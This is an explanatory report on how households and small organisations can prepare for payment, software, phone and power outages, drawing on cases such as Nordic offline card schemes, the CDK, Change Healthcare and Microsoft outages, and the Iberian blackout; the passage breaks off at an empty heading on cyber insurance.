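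The Swedish law doesn't cover cafés, so a household can't assume that its cash will work everywhere. It helps to know which nearby food shop and pharmacy take cash at a staffed till, because self-service tills often take only cards.

Cash machines are a poor fallback because they need power and a connection to the bank, and everyone else will be using them too. In Norway, about 1,450 grocery shops also let customers withdraw cash at the till, which now provides a large share of the country's cash service. According to Norges Bank, this stops working when the terminals switch to the backup system of BankAxept, the national card network. Switching to the backup therefore cuts off much of the cash supply when people most want it.

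### Cards that work without a connection

The Nordic countries have gone further than most in making cards work during a failure. In May 2025, Finland, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Estonia were planning offline card payments in case they lost their internet connections, including through sabotage, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Nordics and Estonia plan offline card payment back-up if internet cut* (2025). Unexplained damage to undersea infrastructure in the Baltic had made such a loss seem more likely.

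Sweden's scheme for offline card payments started on 1 July 2026. The Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026) lists seven card issuers, four processors, both Visa and Mastercard, and the main food and pharmacy chains among the scheme's members. The scheme covers most cards that those issuers have given to adults. Customers can buy food, medicine and fuel during a loss of communications lasting up to seven days, but only with a physical card and its PIN.

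In Denmark, any adult with a Danish Dankort, Mastercard or Visa card can pay offline in most nationwide supermarket chains for at least a week, including through Apple Pay or Google Pay, according to the Danish Payments Council's *Status of the card payment contingency measure in Denmark*. The council expected 40% of pharmacies to join in June 2026 and the rest by the end of September. Danmarks Nationalbank's *Offline card payments as a payment contingency measure* (2023) found that most Danes could keep up basic spending for ten days with offline cards.

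Iceland allows offline card payments of up to 50,000 krónur (roughly €350) per card for necessities such as groceries, fuel and medicine. The Central Bank of Iceland's *Offline card payments* (2026) says that this should be possible from 1 July 2026, though some companies might need longer to introduce it. Holders of older cards first have to activate the function by making one normal purchase with the chip and PIN.

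Norway relies mainly on BankAxept. BankAxept's *Backup solution* promises shops a backup at no extra cost. Under it, the customer confirms the payment with a PIN, or with a signature and identity check. Purchases above 2,500 kroner need approval from the customer's bank. The shop has to make sure its terminal is set up for the backup, so an owner who has never checked may not have it.

This arrangement covers a shrinking share of Norwegian shop payments. BankAxept's part of card payments at Norwegian terminals fell from 74% in 2024 to 70% in 2025. Phones accounted for 37% of payments in shops in March 2026, and Norges Bank warns that cards stored on phones won't necessarily work in an emergency. In Sweden, the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026) treats an offline version of Swish as a priority, but the bank and its partners are still investigating whether it can work.

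The Swedish and Icelandic schemes are five months old, and the central banks' accounts describe how the payments should work, not how they worked in a real failure. The schemes also leave out much of what small businesses sell. Sweden's agreement doesn't include cafés among its essential shops, so a café owner depends on whatever offline mode the payment processor offers.

Some payment processors have an offline mode. The Australian bank Westpac says its terminals can store payments until the network returns, according to Dynamic Business. Each transaction is subject to limits, and customers must insert or swipe their card because contactless payments don't work in this mode. This could cause trouble, since 95% of Australian card payments are contactless and some people will have left their card at home or forgotten their PIN.

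Households can prepare for an outage by paying for groceries with each physical card a few times a year, inserting it and typing the PIN. Norges Bank says this updates the information stored on the chip, including any new emergency function. The practice also shows whether everyone remembers their PIN, which they won't be able to look up in the banking app when the internet is down.

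## Communicating and working while systems are down

A shop that can still take money may have lost its bookings, email or phones in the same failure. Staff can do much of that work by hand, but more slowly, and someone has to type it all in afterwards.

Family doctors have written some of the most detailed instructions for working during an outage, because a clinic can't send everyone home each time its records program stops. *Ready for Downtime* (McCoy, Muenyi and colleagues, 2026) draws on the rules that University of Florida Health uses in its family medicine clinics. *EMR Downtime Contingency Plan* is a template from Doctors of BC, the doctors' association of British Columbia. Most of the advice would suit a hairdresser or a charity equally well.

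### Working by hand

1. Choose one person to take charge, and a deputy. That person decides when to switch to paper and when to switch back.
2. Print a contact list with staff mobile numbers, each vendor's helpline and your account number with it, and the organisations you send work to.
3. Print or save the next day's bookings every evening, with customers' phone numbers.
4. Fill a box with blank schedules, order or visit forms, billing slips and a price list. A clinic also needs prescription pads.
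5. Agree on a second way for staff to reach each other, and have everyone join it now.
6. Write on the box how long to wait before opening it.
7. Decide who will enter the paper records afterwards, and in what order.
8. Practise once a year.

A clinic's offline copy of its charts can be unusable without anyone noticing. Some Canadian records programs download the charts of patients with upcoming appointments every night, but the files open only in the clinic's own records program. Doctors of BC lists this copy as available when the clinic's network or internet line fails, but not when the vendor's systems fail. A clinic should test on a quiet day whether the copy opens when the vendor's servers are out of reach. A printed schedule works whether or not the copy opens, though staff should lock it up and shred it later.

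When only the broadband has failed, a phone's mobile data may be enough to keep the software running. Schechtman, a family doctor in California, found that this used about 500 megabytes and cost about $5 a day. But the office printers didn't work over that connection, which is another reason to print the schedule the evening before.

It helps to know who has failed before ringing anyone. The table adapts the checks that Doctors of BC recommends.

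| What staff see | Likely fault | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Other websites load, but the booking program doesn't | The program's vendor | Ring the vendor and get out the box |
| No website loads on any computer | The router or the broadband company | Check the router's lights, then connect through a phone |
| One computer has no connection, but the others do | That computer or its Wi-Fi | Plug in a cable or use another computer |

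The backup channel should come from a different company than the main one. An office that uses Microsoft's Outlook for email and Teams for chat can lose both at once. Infonaligy (2026), a blog post by an IT services firm, suggests a text-message group, WhatsApp or a conference phone number, and advises switching 10 to 20 minutes into an outage. Messaging apps also rely on cloud companies, as Signal's users found in October 2025, so it's worth keeping everyone's phone number on paper.

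Staff tend to put off switching to paper because the system might come back at any moment. Mathematicians call this choice the ski rental problem, after a skier who must decide whether to rent or buy skis without knowing how many days they will ski. A good rule is to switch once waiting has lost as much working time as switching would. Suppose that moving to paper takes a clinic 15 minutes. If it waits 15 minutes and then switches, it loses 30 minutes at most, twice what it would have lost by switching immediately. If the system returns after five minutes, it loses only five. Working on paper is also slower, which is a reason to wait slightly longer. A café with a queue at the till should wait much less.

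### Entering the backlog

If a clinic sees 20 patients a day and each paper form takes six minutes to type in, every day on paper creates two hours of extra work. With one spare hour a day, staff would need two days to catch up after a one-day outage and about a month after a two-week one.

The clinic should enter new prescriptions, allergies and test results first, because another doctor may rely on them the next morning. Doctors of BC suggests entering billing codes in batches, one day at a time. It also suggests taking the details of people who ring to book during the outage and calling them back once the system is running, which avoids giving two people the same slot.

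Numbering the paper forms makes a missing one easy to spot. If a day produces 20 forms with 15 entries each and the typist gets 1% of the entries wrong, the day's records will contain about three mistakes, so a second person should check the important entries before anyone shreds the paper.

Many outage plans are out of date. Physicians Practice's *8 ways to keep seeing patients when your systems go down* (2026) cites two polls by an American association of medical practice managers. In 2021, 82% of respondents had a procedure for outages, but in 2024 only 29% had updated theirs in the previous year. An old plan may still list the helpline of a vendor the clinic no longer uses.

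### The Microsoft email failure

Microsoft's email outage on 12 November 2026 disrupted organisations in at least 74 countries, according to Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours* (2026). Many people turned to the phone. Kerner (2026), in *When Microsoft went down, the phone picked up the slack*, reports that some firms used calls to stay in touch with customers and partners, and that the outage also disrupted businesses that weren't Microsoft's customers. A firm that uses another email provider still can't email a client whose mailbox is down.

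Some Japanese offices went back to their fax machines during a Microsoft 365 outage (Udinmwen, 2026, *Microsoft 365 outage forces Japanese workers back to fax machines*). Udinmwen also reports that the outage paralysed 78% of Japanese companies, which is hard to believe if "paralysed" means that they stopped working, since most firms can do something for a day without email.

Organisations that already had another way for the public to reach them coped more easily. The UK Supreme Court received no emails during the outage, but its online portal and contact forms worked normally, according to ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026). A small firm can also use a web form, but should check that the form stores messages on the website. Many forms only email them to the owner, so they fail when the mailbox does.

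British health services had more trouble. Almost all NHS hospital trusts lost email, some staff used paper records, and hospitals cancelled some appointments and operations, including caesareans, according to *Microsoft Outage Raises Questions Over UK Control of Critical Digital Infrastructure* (Breese, 2026). An opposition MP told Parliament about a woman who could not send urgent cancer referrals, a man who could not pay his staff and a pharmacist who could not dispense prescriptions. The minister replied that emergency departments had stayed open and that there had been no major impact on critical services. Both accounts could be true, because emergency departments can stay open while cancer referrals are delayed. Nobody has yet published a count of the patients affected.

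In July 2024, the CrowdStrike failure took down the records program that 58% of British family doctors use. The NHS relied on paper records, handwritten prescriptions and ordinary phone lines, according to Computer Weekly's *Global Microsoft outage hits NHS GP IT system*. Paper was less useful in the November 2026 Microsoft outage, because much of the trouble was in passing messages between organisations. *UK pharmacies hit by Microsoft outage* (Marshall, 2026) reports that pharmacies could not reach doctors' surgeries through the NHS email system. Ireland's health service agreed alternative prescription arrangements with medical organisations on the morning of 13 November, according to *HSE, Cork councils and State services hit by global Microsoft outage* (Cunningham, 2026). A clinic can make such arrangements in advance by asking its nearest pharmacy what it will accept when email is down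 and which number to ring.

KIRO 7's *Experts provide tips to prepare for future tech outages* (2026) describes a man who couldn't print his documents because the UPS Store couldn't accept Outlook emails. A copy on a memory stick might have helped. According to ABC News, the Microsoft outage also disrupted some services connected with the AI assistant Claude, so Claude wasn't a dependable substitute that day.

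The outage didn't destroy any email, but Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) advises people to check that anything important they sent on the Thursday or Friday arrived. When a mailbox can't be reached, the sender's system keeps trying for a limited time, which may be several days or only one, so a long outage can leave a message undelivered. The sender usually gets a failure notice, but it is easy to miss among the late mail.

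### Car dealers on paper

American car dealers had to work by hand for much longer. CDK Global sells the software that about 15,000 North American dealerships use for sales contracts, loans, parts, repairs and accounts. On 19 June 2024 it shut down its systems because of a ransomware attack. It began to bring them back, suffered a second attack the same day and shut them down again. Nearly all dealers had the main system back by about 4 July.

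In the meantime, staff wrote contracts and repair orders by hand and tracked parts in spreadsheets. They couldn't easily look up a customer's history or check what was in stock. Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy that works with the car industry, estimated that dealers lost $1.02 billion over three weeks, or about $68,000 per dealership. The total included losses from about 56,200 missed new-car sales.

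The lost sales were a small share of the total. An American dealership sells very roughly 80 new cars a month, or 55 in three weeks, so 15,000 dealerships would sell about 825,000. On those figures, dealers lost about 7% of their sales, or closer to 10% if a third of CDK's customers didn't sell new cars. Working on paper seems to have saved most of the sales, and some of the other buyers presumably came back in July. The dealers also paid for extra staff time and for interest on cars that stayed on the lot.

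A café or a clinic may not do as well. People will sit through an hour of handwritten forms to buy a $48,000 car, but few would do that for a haircut. Dealers also had older employees who remembered paper contracts, but those at a small firm may have retired. The second attack is a reason to keep using paper for a day or two after the software returns.

### Errors and delays

Hospitals have the best measurements of what goes wrong when staff have to work on paper. Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2018) searched about 80,000 safety reports from an American hospital group and found 76 that involved a records system outage. Almost half concerned laboratory tests, and about 15% medication. In 46% of these 76 reports, staff either had no procedure for the outage or hadn't followed it, and in only 28% had they clearly followed one.

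These reports help show where to be careful, but they don't show how often manual work causes mistakes, because staff report only some errors and the study didn't count the patients who came to no harm. Information most often goes astray when it passes from one team to another, so every sheet should carry the patient's full name and date of birth, even if it stays in the building.

Larsen, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) found that laboratory results took 62% longer on average during outages. If a small clinic that normally sees 20 patients a day slows down by the same amount, it can see only about 12. The person in charge should decide by mid-morning which appointments to postpone, starting with the routine ones, so that the waiting room doesn't fill up.

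### When a phone network fails

On 8 July 2022 a maintenance error brought down the network of Rogers, one of Canada's largest phone and internet companies. More than 12 million customers lost service, many for about a day, and debit card payments failed across the country. Rogers' engineers relied on the same network to communicate and to reach the equipment they had to repair. A review for Canada's telecoms regulator found that they took 14 hours to identify the cause. The company had too few phones on rival networks to hand out. A small office makes the same mistake if it plans to discuss an email outage by email.

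Optus, an Australian network with about 10 million customers, failed for most of 8 November 2023. The regulator found that 2,145 people could not get through to the emergency number, 000. Optus did not check afterwards on 369 people who had tried to call, and it paid penalties of more than A$12 million.

The UK government's *Phone and broadband outages* says that a mobile phone can normally make an emergency call on any network, and this holds for most local faults. But a phone looks for another network only if it can't find its own. In the Rogers failure and in parts of the Optus one, masts kept transmitting after the network behind them had stopped working, so some phones stayed connected to them and couldn't make emergency calls.

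Anyone whose emergency call fails should try a phone on a different network, or a landline. The government's advice also includes calling over Wi-Fi, which helps when the local mast is at fault. Wi-Fi calling would not have helped Optus customers much, because the calls still go through the phone company's central systems. Taking out the SIM card makes some phones search for another network. Phones without a SIM can call the emergency services in Canada and Australia but not in Britain, so people in Britain should leave it in.

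The second phone has to use a different underlying network. Smaller brands often rent capacity from a larger operator. In Australia, Amaysim uses the Optus network, and its customers lost service when Optus customers did.

In the 2023 Optus failure, about one customer in 4,700 tried and failed to reach the emergency services. For a household of four on the same network, that is about one in 1,170. If such a failure happened once every five years, the yearly chance would be roughly one in 5,850. A prepaid SIM in an old phone might cost 15 a year, so it would break even if the average harm from a failed emergency call were valued at about 88,000. Governments commonly value preventing a death at several million, so the SIM would break even if one such call in 25 or 30 led to a death. A neighbour on another network offers nearly the same protection for free, provided they are at home.

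A failure can also affect only emergency calls. In September 2025 a firewall upgrade at Optus blocked hundreds of them for about 13 hours while ordinary calls kept working, and officials investigated several deaths. Customers could not have known in advance, so the second phone was the only practical fallback.

### The Iberian blackout

The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal began as a power grid failure, and investigators found no cyberattack, but it is a good recent example of what people need when almost everything stops at once. Power returned to most homes that night or early the next morning.

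Many phone masts had batteries that lasted only a few hours, so people could often call or read the news at first but not later. Strangers gathered around car radios, and shops sold out of battery radios. Trains stopped between stations with tens of thousands of passengers on board. Some pharmacies could not open electronic prescriptions.

Several of the deaths the Spanish press linked to the blackout happened at home. A woman who depended on a breathing machine died after it lost power. Three members of a family in Galicia died from generator fumes, and a woman in Madrid died in a fire apparently started by a candle. The family might have lived if the generator had been outside, and the woman in Madrid might have lived if she had used a torch. Households that buy emergency equipment need to know how to use it safely.

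In Britain, phone companies must give a free backup battery to landline customers who depend on a personal alarm. The battery must last at least an hour, and many last much longer, but an hour would have been far too short for the outage in Spain. The UK government advises asking the maker of an alarm or glucose sensor what happens when the network is down, and agreeing with neighbours on who will check on anyone vulnerable.

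### What the household of four needs

One member of the family takes medication every day, and the family relies heavily on one parent's phone. The costs in this table are rough yearly figures in pounds, spread over the life of each item.

| Item | When the software fails but the power stays on | In a power cut | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper list of phone numbers, and an agreed meeting place | Useful | Useful | Free |
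| A week's tablets and a paper copy of the prescription | Useful | Useful | Free |
| Old phone with a prepaid SIM on another network | Useful | Useful until the masts lose power | 15 |
| Battery or wind-up radio | Rarely needed | Useful | 2 |
| Power bank for charging phones | Rarely needed | Useful | 4 |
| Two torches | Not needed | Useful | 1.50 |
| Food for three days that needs no cooking | Useful if shops can't take payment or get deliveries | Useful | Almost free, if the family eats and replaces it |
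| 36 litres of drinking water | Not needed | Useful if the taps depend on a pump | 6 |

The total is £28.50 a year, more than half of it for the second phone. The first two items cost nothing and cover the household's two most urgent needs, so they should come first. The family should also keep a little cash. If the medicine needs a fridge, a parent should ask the pharmacist how long it keeps without one. Most insulin, for example, lasts about four weeks at room temperature.

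The UK government also suggests downloading maps and knowing a second route home, which would mostly help a parent who is at work when the phones fail. Children need a plan too, since their school may be unable to reach either parent. In *Doomsday mistakes to avoid as mass outages hit US* (Skinner, 2026), Tricia Wachtendorf, who directs a disaster research centre at the University of Delaware, advises separated parents and families with a child at college to compare plans instead of assuming they have the same one.

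### Three days of food and water

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency and others tell households to keep at least three days' food and water. This advice is meant for hurricanes, floods and earthquakes, which can cut off roads and break pipes. In November 2026, email, flights and some banks failed but water and power stayed on, so stored supplies would not have helped anyone send a payment.

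Software failures can also disrupt food supplies, because supermarkets rely on software to order stock. In spring 2025, cyberattacks on the British retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op left gaps on shelves for weeks. Most people could go to another shop, but Co-op was the only supermarket on some Scottish islands, so stored food mattered much more there. It also matters more for anyone who needs a particular baby formula or special diet.

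Households may need stored water if a failure affects the power supply or the water company. Homes with their own well lose water as soon as the pump stops, and so do the upper floors of some tall buildings. British advice is to store about three litres of drinking water per person per day, or ten to cover cooking and washing too. For a family of four over three days, that is 36 or 120 litres. A family in a house with mains pressure can reasonably store the smaller amount.

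The three-day rule is therefore good general advice, and it also covers the rare software failures that spread to power or water. A household with little money or space should start with the medicine and the phone numbers.

### Whether preparation helps

There is little evidence that emergency kits work. In *Lack of Evidence Supporting the Effectiveness of Disaster Supply Kits*, Heagele (2016) looked for studies showing that households with kits came through disasters better, and found none. Such a study would be hard to do because researchers can't randomly assign disasters, and people who prepare differ from those who don't. The lack of evidence is a reason not to spend much money on a kit, though simple items such as a torch are still useful.

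Research on social contact is somewhat better. Semenza and colleagues (1996) compared 339 people who died in the Chicago heatwave of July 1995 with neighbours of similar age who survived. People who lived alone were about twice as likely to have died, and those with friends in the city were less likely to have died. Part of the difference may be that healthier people find it easier to keep friends. James Kendra, Wachtendorf's fellow director, told Skinner that practically every study of disaster has shown the importance of self-help groups. Knowing the neighbours costs nothing, so this evidence is easier to act on.

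For organisations, the hospital safety reports provide some weak evidence that following the procedure prevents harm. Staff had often skipped it in the reported incidents, but the researchers couldn't tell how often staff skipped it without anything going wrong. A yearly drill at least shows whether staff can find the forms.

### Rumours and panic buying

People start offering explanations for an outage before the company can publish its own. During a failure of Microsoft's cloud in October 2025, a customer told the newspaper columnist Meredith (2025) that hackers were taking advantage of the US government shutdown. Microsoft traced the failure to a system error. Skinner describes how, in November 2026, people online warned of cyberattacks and even of the "end of days".

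Hackers are sometimes to blame for a software failure. On 17 November Optimizely, which supplies digital tools to other companies, reported a security incident, according to ABC News' *Cybersecurity expert shares why people should have a 'digital disaster plan'* (2026). Vendors don't always know the cause at first. Cloudflare's engineers, for example, initially mistook a fault in their own systems for an attack. For the first few hours, the cause makes little difference to a café. The owner needs to know whether the fault is in the café or at the vendor, and can find out by ringing another business that uses the same service.

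The November outages also sent Americans to the shops. Matarese (2026), in *Shoppers stocking up on doomsday supplies, but is it really necessary?*, reports that the warehouse chains Sam's Club and Costco saw a huge surge in business. Wachtendorf calls widespread panic a myth and says it is harder to get people to take precautions at all. But shelves can empty without panic if enough households stock up at once. If 1,000 households normally buy a week's food every week, and 200 of them each buy three extra weeks' worth in the same week, the shops' sales rise by 60% that week.

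Panic buying can also do more harm than the failure behind it. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the American east coast, to shut its pipeline for several days. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and more than 10,000 petrol stations ran dry, some of them in areas the pipeline didn't supply. A family that adds two tins to its weekly shop will have its three days' food within a couple of months and won't need to panic buy.

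### Scams after an outage

Criminals take advantage of outages because victims expect someone to contact them. Within days of the CDK attack, the company warned that people were phoning dealers and posing as its staff to get into their systems. After the CrowdStrike failure, criminals offered fake repair tools. Rogers' customers received texts promising a refund if they followed a link.

When a vendor's own systems have failed, the customer usually has nothing to repair, as Office Watch told readers about the Microsoft outage. A caller who offers to fix your mailbox is therefore almost certainly lying. You can check whether a refund is real by signing in to your account in the usual way instead of following a link.

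Firms are also easier to fool while they are using their second channel. Staff may be getting messages from colleagues' personal phones for the first time, so a text from an unknown number that seems to be from the boss is more believable than usual. Staff can prevent most of this by calling the supposed sender on the number in the printed contact list before they send money or passwords. Firms can also reduce the risk by not announcing on social media which systems are down and how they are working around the problem.

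The riskiest time may be when email comes back. Hundreds of messages can arrive in an hour, which makes it easy to miss that an invoice or password reset is fake. It's safer to leave invoices until the next day.

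## Choosing suppliers, reading contracts and buying insurance

How long staff have to work by hand depends mostly on the supplier that failed, and by then a small customer has little influence over it. Before signing a contract, a café can compare suppliers, ask questions and decide how much of its work to give to one company, even though it can't inspect a vendor's data centre or rewrite its standard contract.

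### How two failures reached small clients

On 2 July 2021, the criminal gang REvil attacked hundreds of businesses through VSA, a program made by the American company Kaseya. Managed service providers use VSA to look after their clients' computers remotely. According to IBM, the attackers planted malicious code in its update mechanism. Kaseya said they had reached fewer than 60 of its direct customers. Many of those were managed service providers, so the ransomware spread to their clients too, and Kaseya put the total at fewer than 1,500 businesses, according to Redmondmag's *REvil Ransomware Attacks* (2021).

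The Swedish supermarket chain Coop had to close 800 shops after a ransomware attack through Kaseya's VSA software, which another firm, Visma Esscom, used to maintain Coop's tills. According to Wikipedia's *Kaseya VSA ransomware attack*, the shops stayed shut for almost a week, and some were in villages with no other food shop. Coop didn't pay a ransom and rebuilt its systems from scratch.

The attackers got in through copies of VSA that customers ran on their own servers. Kaseya found no evidence of a break-in among customers who used the version it hosted, but it switched that version off as a precaution, and those customers went without it for more than a week.

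The other case involved CTS, which ran computer systems for British law firms, many of them handling house sales. A cyberattack in November 2023 disrupted about 80 firms. Today's Conveyancer reports that the effect depended on how much each firm relied on CTS. Some lost email, phones and case files and could not complete purchases, while others still had email and phones. CTS had restored everything by 22 December, after nearly a month.

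Home buyers had no contract with CTS, their law firms' IT supplier, so anyone who lost money had to complain to their law firm. If the firm's answer didn't satisfy them, they could go to the Legal Ombudsman, who would ask whether the firm had taken all reasonable steps against an attack, according to the BBC's *CTS cyber-attack*. A small firm that outsources its IT may therefore still have to answer to its clients when the supplier fails.

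Charles Russell Speechlys, a law firm that didn't use CTS, still had to check whether the solicitors and lenders on the other side of each sale did. A family buying a home can't check every firm involved, but it can avoid ending its tenancy on the day it is due to move.

### A large vendor, a local provider or your own machine

| Arrangement | Chance of failure | Usual length | What fails together |
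|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud vendor | Low for each service | Hours, occasionally a day | Your services, and those of other vendors that rent from the same company |
| Small local provider | Varies widely | Hours for a fault, weeks after a serious attack | Everything you gave that provider, for all its clients |
| Your own machine | High, unless someone skilled looks after it | An hour to several weeks, depending on spare parts and backups | Everything on that machine, but nobody else's |

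These outage lengths come from only a few cases. The large cloud failures of 2025 and 2026 lasted between a few hours and a day, while CTS took a month to recover. The press mostly reports the worst failures of small providers, so a typical one is probably much shorter, though recovery from an attack can be slow because all the provider's clients need help at once.

Suppliers can spend more on security than each of their clients could, but they also attract more attackers. A 2023 ransomware attack on one cloud provider stopped 60 American credit unions at once, according to an International Monetary Fund article reposted by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce.

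Chang, Dice and colleagues (2025) found in *Cyber Vulnerabilities at Large US Financial Institutions* that outside suppliers often had more security weaknesses than the institutions they served. But those institutions employ security teams, and a supplier is nearly always better protected than a café.

Suppose a clinic can buy four services from one large vendor, whose failures take down all four for one day every two years on average. It could instead buy them from four unrelated small vendors, each of which fails for one day a year on average. It would then lose one service on about four days a year, but would lose two on the same day only about once in 60 years.

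Suppose a clinic can buy four services from one large vendor or from four small ones. With the large vendor, it expects to lose all four services for half a day a year. With the small vendors, it expects to lose one service at a time, for a total of four days a year. If losing all four costs 1,200 a day and losing one costs 200, outages cost 600 a year with the large vendor and 800 with the small ones. If losing all four costs 2,000 a day, the small vendors are cheaper, at 800 against 1,000. But the small vendors may all rent from the same cloud company, in which case the clinic would face that company's outages as well as each vendor's own.

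Most small organisations would do well to keep their email and files with a large vendor and their phones with an unrelated one. A local provider can set up the computers and answer questions, as long as the owner has a separate administrator login and could carry on without the provider. Running a server in-house makes sense mainly if someone on the staff can repair it, and the organisation still needs a copy of the data elsewhere.

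### Change Healthcare and two surveys of doctors

Change Healthcare is the largest medical claims clearinghouse in the United States. A clearinghouse passes doctors' bills to insurers and returns the payments, along with a record of what each one is for. The Office of Financial Research (2024), part of the US Treasury, reports that about 189,000 medical providers used Change's services. On 21 February 2024 Change discovered a ransomware attack and took its systems offline. It had backups, but it hadn't separated them properly from its network, so the attack reached them too.

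The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, surveyed practices twice. Its *Change Healthcare cyberattack impact* (2024) summarises answers from just over 1,400 people, of whom 1,097 came from practices with ten doctors or fewer, including 432 from single-doctor practices. The follow-up of the same title (2024) covers 593 people, who were not the same group.

| | 26 March to 3 April | 19 to 24 April |
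|---|---|---|
| Lost income from unpaid claims | 80% | 90% |
| Lost income from claims they couldn't submit | 78% | 80% |
| Lost income because they couldn't charge patients their share | 51% | 63% |
| Spent extra staff time on billing | 85% | 91% |
| Used personal money for the practice's expenses | 55% | 62% |
| Could not buy supplies | 44% | 42% |
| Could not pay staff | 31% | 34% |
| Relied on private bank loans | No figure | 29% |
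| Cut office hours | 15% | 15% |

In the April survey, two months after the attack, 26% of respondents said their income in the previous week was more than 70% below normal. One doctor had used retirement savings to pay staff, and another was borrowing at 14% interest.

The AMA calls both surveys informal. It distributed them through medical associations, and doctors in trouble had more reason to answer. Respondents could also skip questions. Only 786 people answered the March question about personal money, and 55% of them, about 430 people, said they had used their own. If nobody who skipped the question had done so, the share of all respondents would be 31%. Even that would mean hundreds of owners were paying their practice's bills themselves. The rise to 62% in April may also have come from practices that had recovered and stopped replying.

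### Advances and how they ended

In March, 443 people answered a question about where their emergency money came from. Of these, 55% had used their own money, and nearly 25% had received help from UnitedHealth Group, which owns Change, and its subsidiary Optum. Another 12% had help from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, 4.5% from other insurers and 0.7% from state Medicaid programmes, which insure people on low incomes.

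The Office of Financial Research estimates that advances from UnitedHealth and Medicare totalled $9.7 billion, or about 2.6% of the claims that Change normally handles in a quarter. That percentage understates the help, because many of those claims still reached insurers, either late or by another route. But the money didn't go where it was most needed. The University of Minnesota's *Examining impact of federal relief program after major healthcare cyberattack* summarises an analysis of nearly 4,400 hospitals, of which only 11% received a Medicare advance. Rural and independent hospitals were more likely to miss out, and more than 300 hospitals with large losses got nothing. Most hospitals that got an advance received more than they had lost.

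UnitedHealth's loans were interest-free, and practices had to repay them 45 days after claims processing returned to normal, according to the North Carolina Medical Society's *Cyberattack Aftermath*. UnitedHealth and the practices disagreed about when that was. In 2025 the AMA complained that Optum was demanding repayment within five business days and threatening to withhold practices' current insurance payments, and Optum replied that it was arranging flexible repayment plans (Fierce Healthcare's *AMA urges Optum to take an individualized approach to seeking repayment*). Two small Minnesota providers sued to stop the collection (the Star Tribune's *Facing financial jeopardy, clinics sue to stop UnitedHealth from collecting*). In June 2026, the American Academy of Family Physicians still listed repayment among its members' problems (*Change Healthcare cyberattack and outage*, 2024).

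### Which practices coped better

The figures below come from *Change Healthcare Impact* (2024), which reports a Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA) survey of 205 managers of doctors' practices. HFMA ran the survey at about the same time as the AMA's and separated practices whose main clearinghouse was Change from those that mainly used another.

| | Change was the main clearinghouse | Another was |
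|---|---|---|
| More than 20% of daily claims disrupted | 87% | 39% |
| Cash-flow trouble | 86% | 60% |
| Switched temporarily to another clearinghouse | 49% | 22% |
| Expected loan or financing costs if the outage went on for another 30 days | 61% | 35% |

Practices that mainly used a clearinghouse other than Change Healthcare did much better at sending claims but only somewhat better at getting paid. The Office of Financial Research offers a likely reason. Change had exclusive contracts with more than a third of its clients, and some insurers accepted claims only through Change, so doctors who used a rival clearinghouse still couldn't send claims to those insurers. Change later waived the exclusivity clauses, but connecting to a new clearinghouse was slow.

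HFMA's comparison concerns the main clearinghouse, so it can't show whether having a backup helped. The AMA's April survey helps explain why so few practices could simply switch. Among those that hadn't switched, 54% cited the time it would take, 36% exclusive contracts or incompatible insurer systems, 32% their own software and 25% the price. Switching also caused errors, and one practice that switched had 9,000 claims refused.

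Cash reserves seem to have mattered at least as much. Hospitals of every size received about 17% less than expected in the first quarter of 2024, according to the Office of Financial Research, but large ones came through more easily because they typically hold enough cash to run for four to ten months. Small practices rarely have that much. The Medical Group Management Association, which represents practice managers, said at the time that most practices had a line of credit but many had no reserves, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

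O'Reilly, in *Change Healthcare outage leaves physician practices reeling*, describes a practice that relied on both credit and alternative suppliers. Maniya Health, a New Jersey practice with 40 employees, lost 95% of its income overnight. By luck, it had increased its credit line days earlier, and it borrowed nearly $200,000, which kept it open without layoffs. The billing team printed thousands of claims and sent them by courier. After some weeks the practice connected to three other clearinghouses, which brought back most of its income, and by April it was earning about 85% of normal. If it had set up even one of those connections beforehand, it would have needed to borrow less.

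### How much cash to hold

A business whose income is interrupted still has to pay wages and suppliers. Suppose the café's card company stops paying out for two weeks (12 trading days), though customers can still pay by card. The café sells 2,000 a day, 80% of it by card, so 19,200 arrives late. Over the two weeks it takes 4,800 in cash and has to pay 7,000 in wages and 9,600 for ingredients. That leaves it 11,800 short, not counting rent.

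Holding 11,800 in a bank account instead of an investment that earns 3% more costs about 350 a year. A credit line of the same size might cost less, but the bank can refuse or reduce it if the owner asks in the middle of a crisis. MGMA advises practices to arrange one in advance and to know how many days' expenses their cash would cover. It is reasonable to hold two or three weeks' wages in cash, some of it at the second bank, and the rest as agreed credit.

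### What a contract gives back

Vendors' standard contracts usually promise a level of availability and offer a service credit, a discount on a later bill, if the vendor misses it. Many small vendors make no such promise. Microsoft has for years promised 99.9% monthly availability for its online office programs, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime a month. Customers who claim get a credit of 25% of the month's fee if availability falls below 99.9%, 50% below 99% and 100% below 95%.

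Suppose the café pays 60 a month for its till software, on the same terms as Microsoft's, and the software fails for 24 hours. Availability that month is 96.7%, so the café gets a credit of 30, which covers 2.5% of the 1,200 it lost by closing for the day. If the vendor refunded only the day's fee, the café would get 2.

Vendors also limit their liability, commonly to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and most contracts exclude lost profits. The café's limit would be 720, but since its whole loss is lost profit, it would probably get nothing beyond the credit. Large customers face the same kind of limit. After the CrowdStrike failure, Delta Air Lines said it had lost about $500 million, and CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped the vendor's liability in the single-digit millions.

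These terms are hard on customers, but a vendor could not easily offer much more at the same price. If 10,000 cafés each pay 60 a month, the vendor earns 600,000 a month. Compensating each café 1,200 for one lost day would cost 12 million, or 20 months' income. Courts in some countries can set aside unreasonable limits on compensation, though few cafés would sue over 1,200.

The most useful contract clauses for a small customer are those about leaving. Contracts often give customers 30 to 90 days after closing an account to download their data. Customers should check that an export includes attachments and past records, that another program can open it, and that it doesn't cost extra. Some laws now give customers a right to switch, but that right doesn't help when the vendor's export page is down, so customers still need a monthly copy of their data.

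Contract length matters too. Paying yearly for the till software might save 15%, or 108 a year. An owner who doesn't yet know how reliable the vendor is can reasonably pay monthly for the first year instead, so that they can leave after a bad month.

### Cyber insurance

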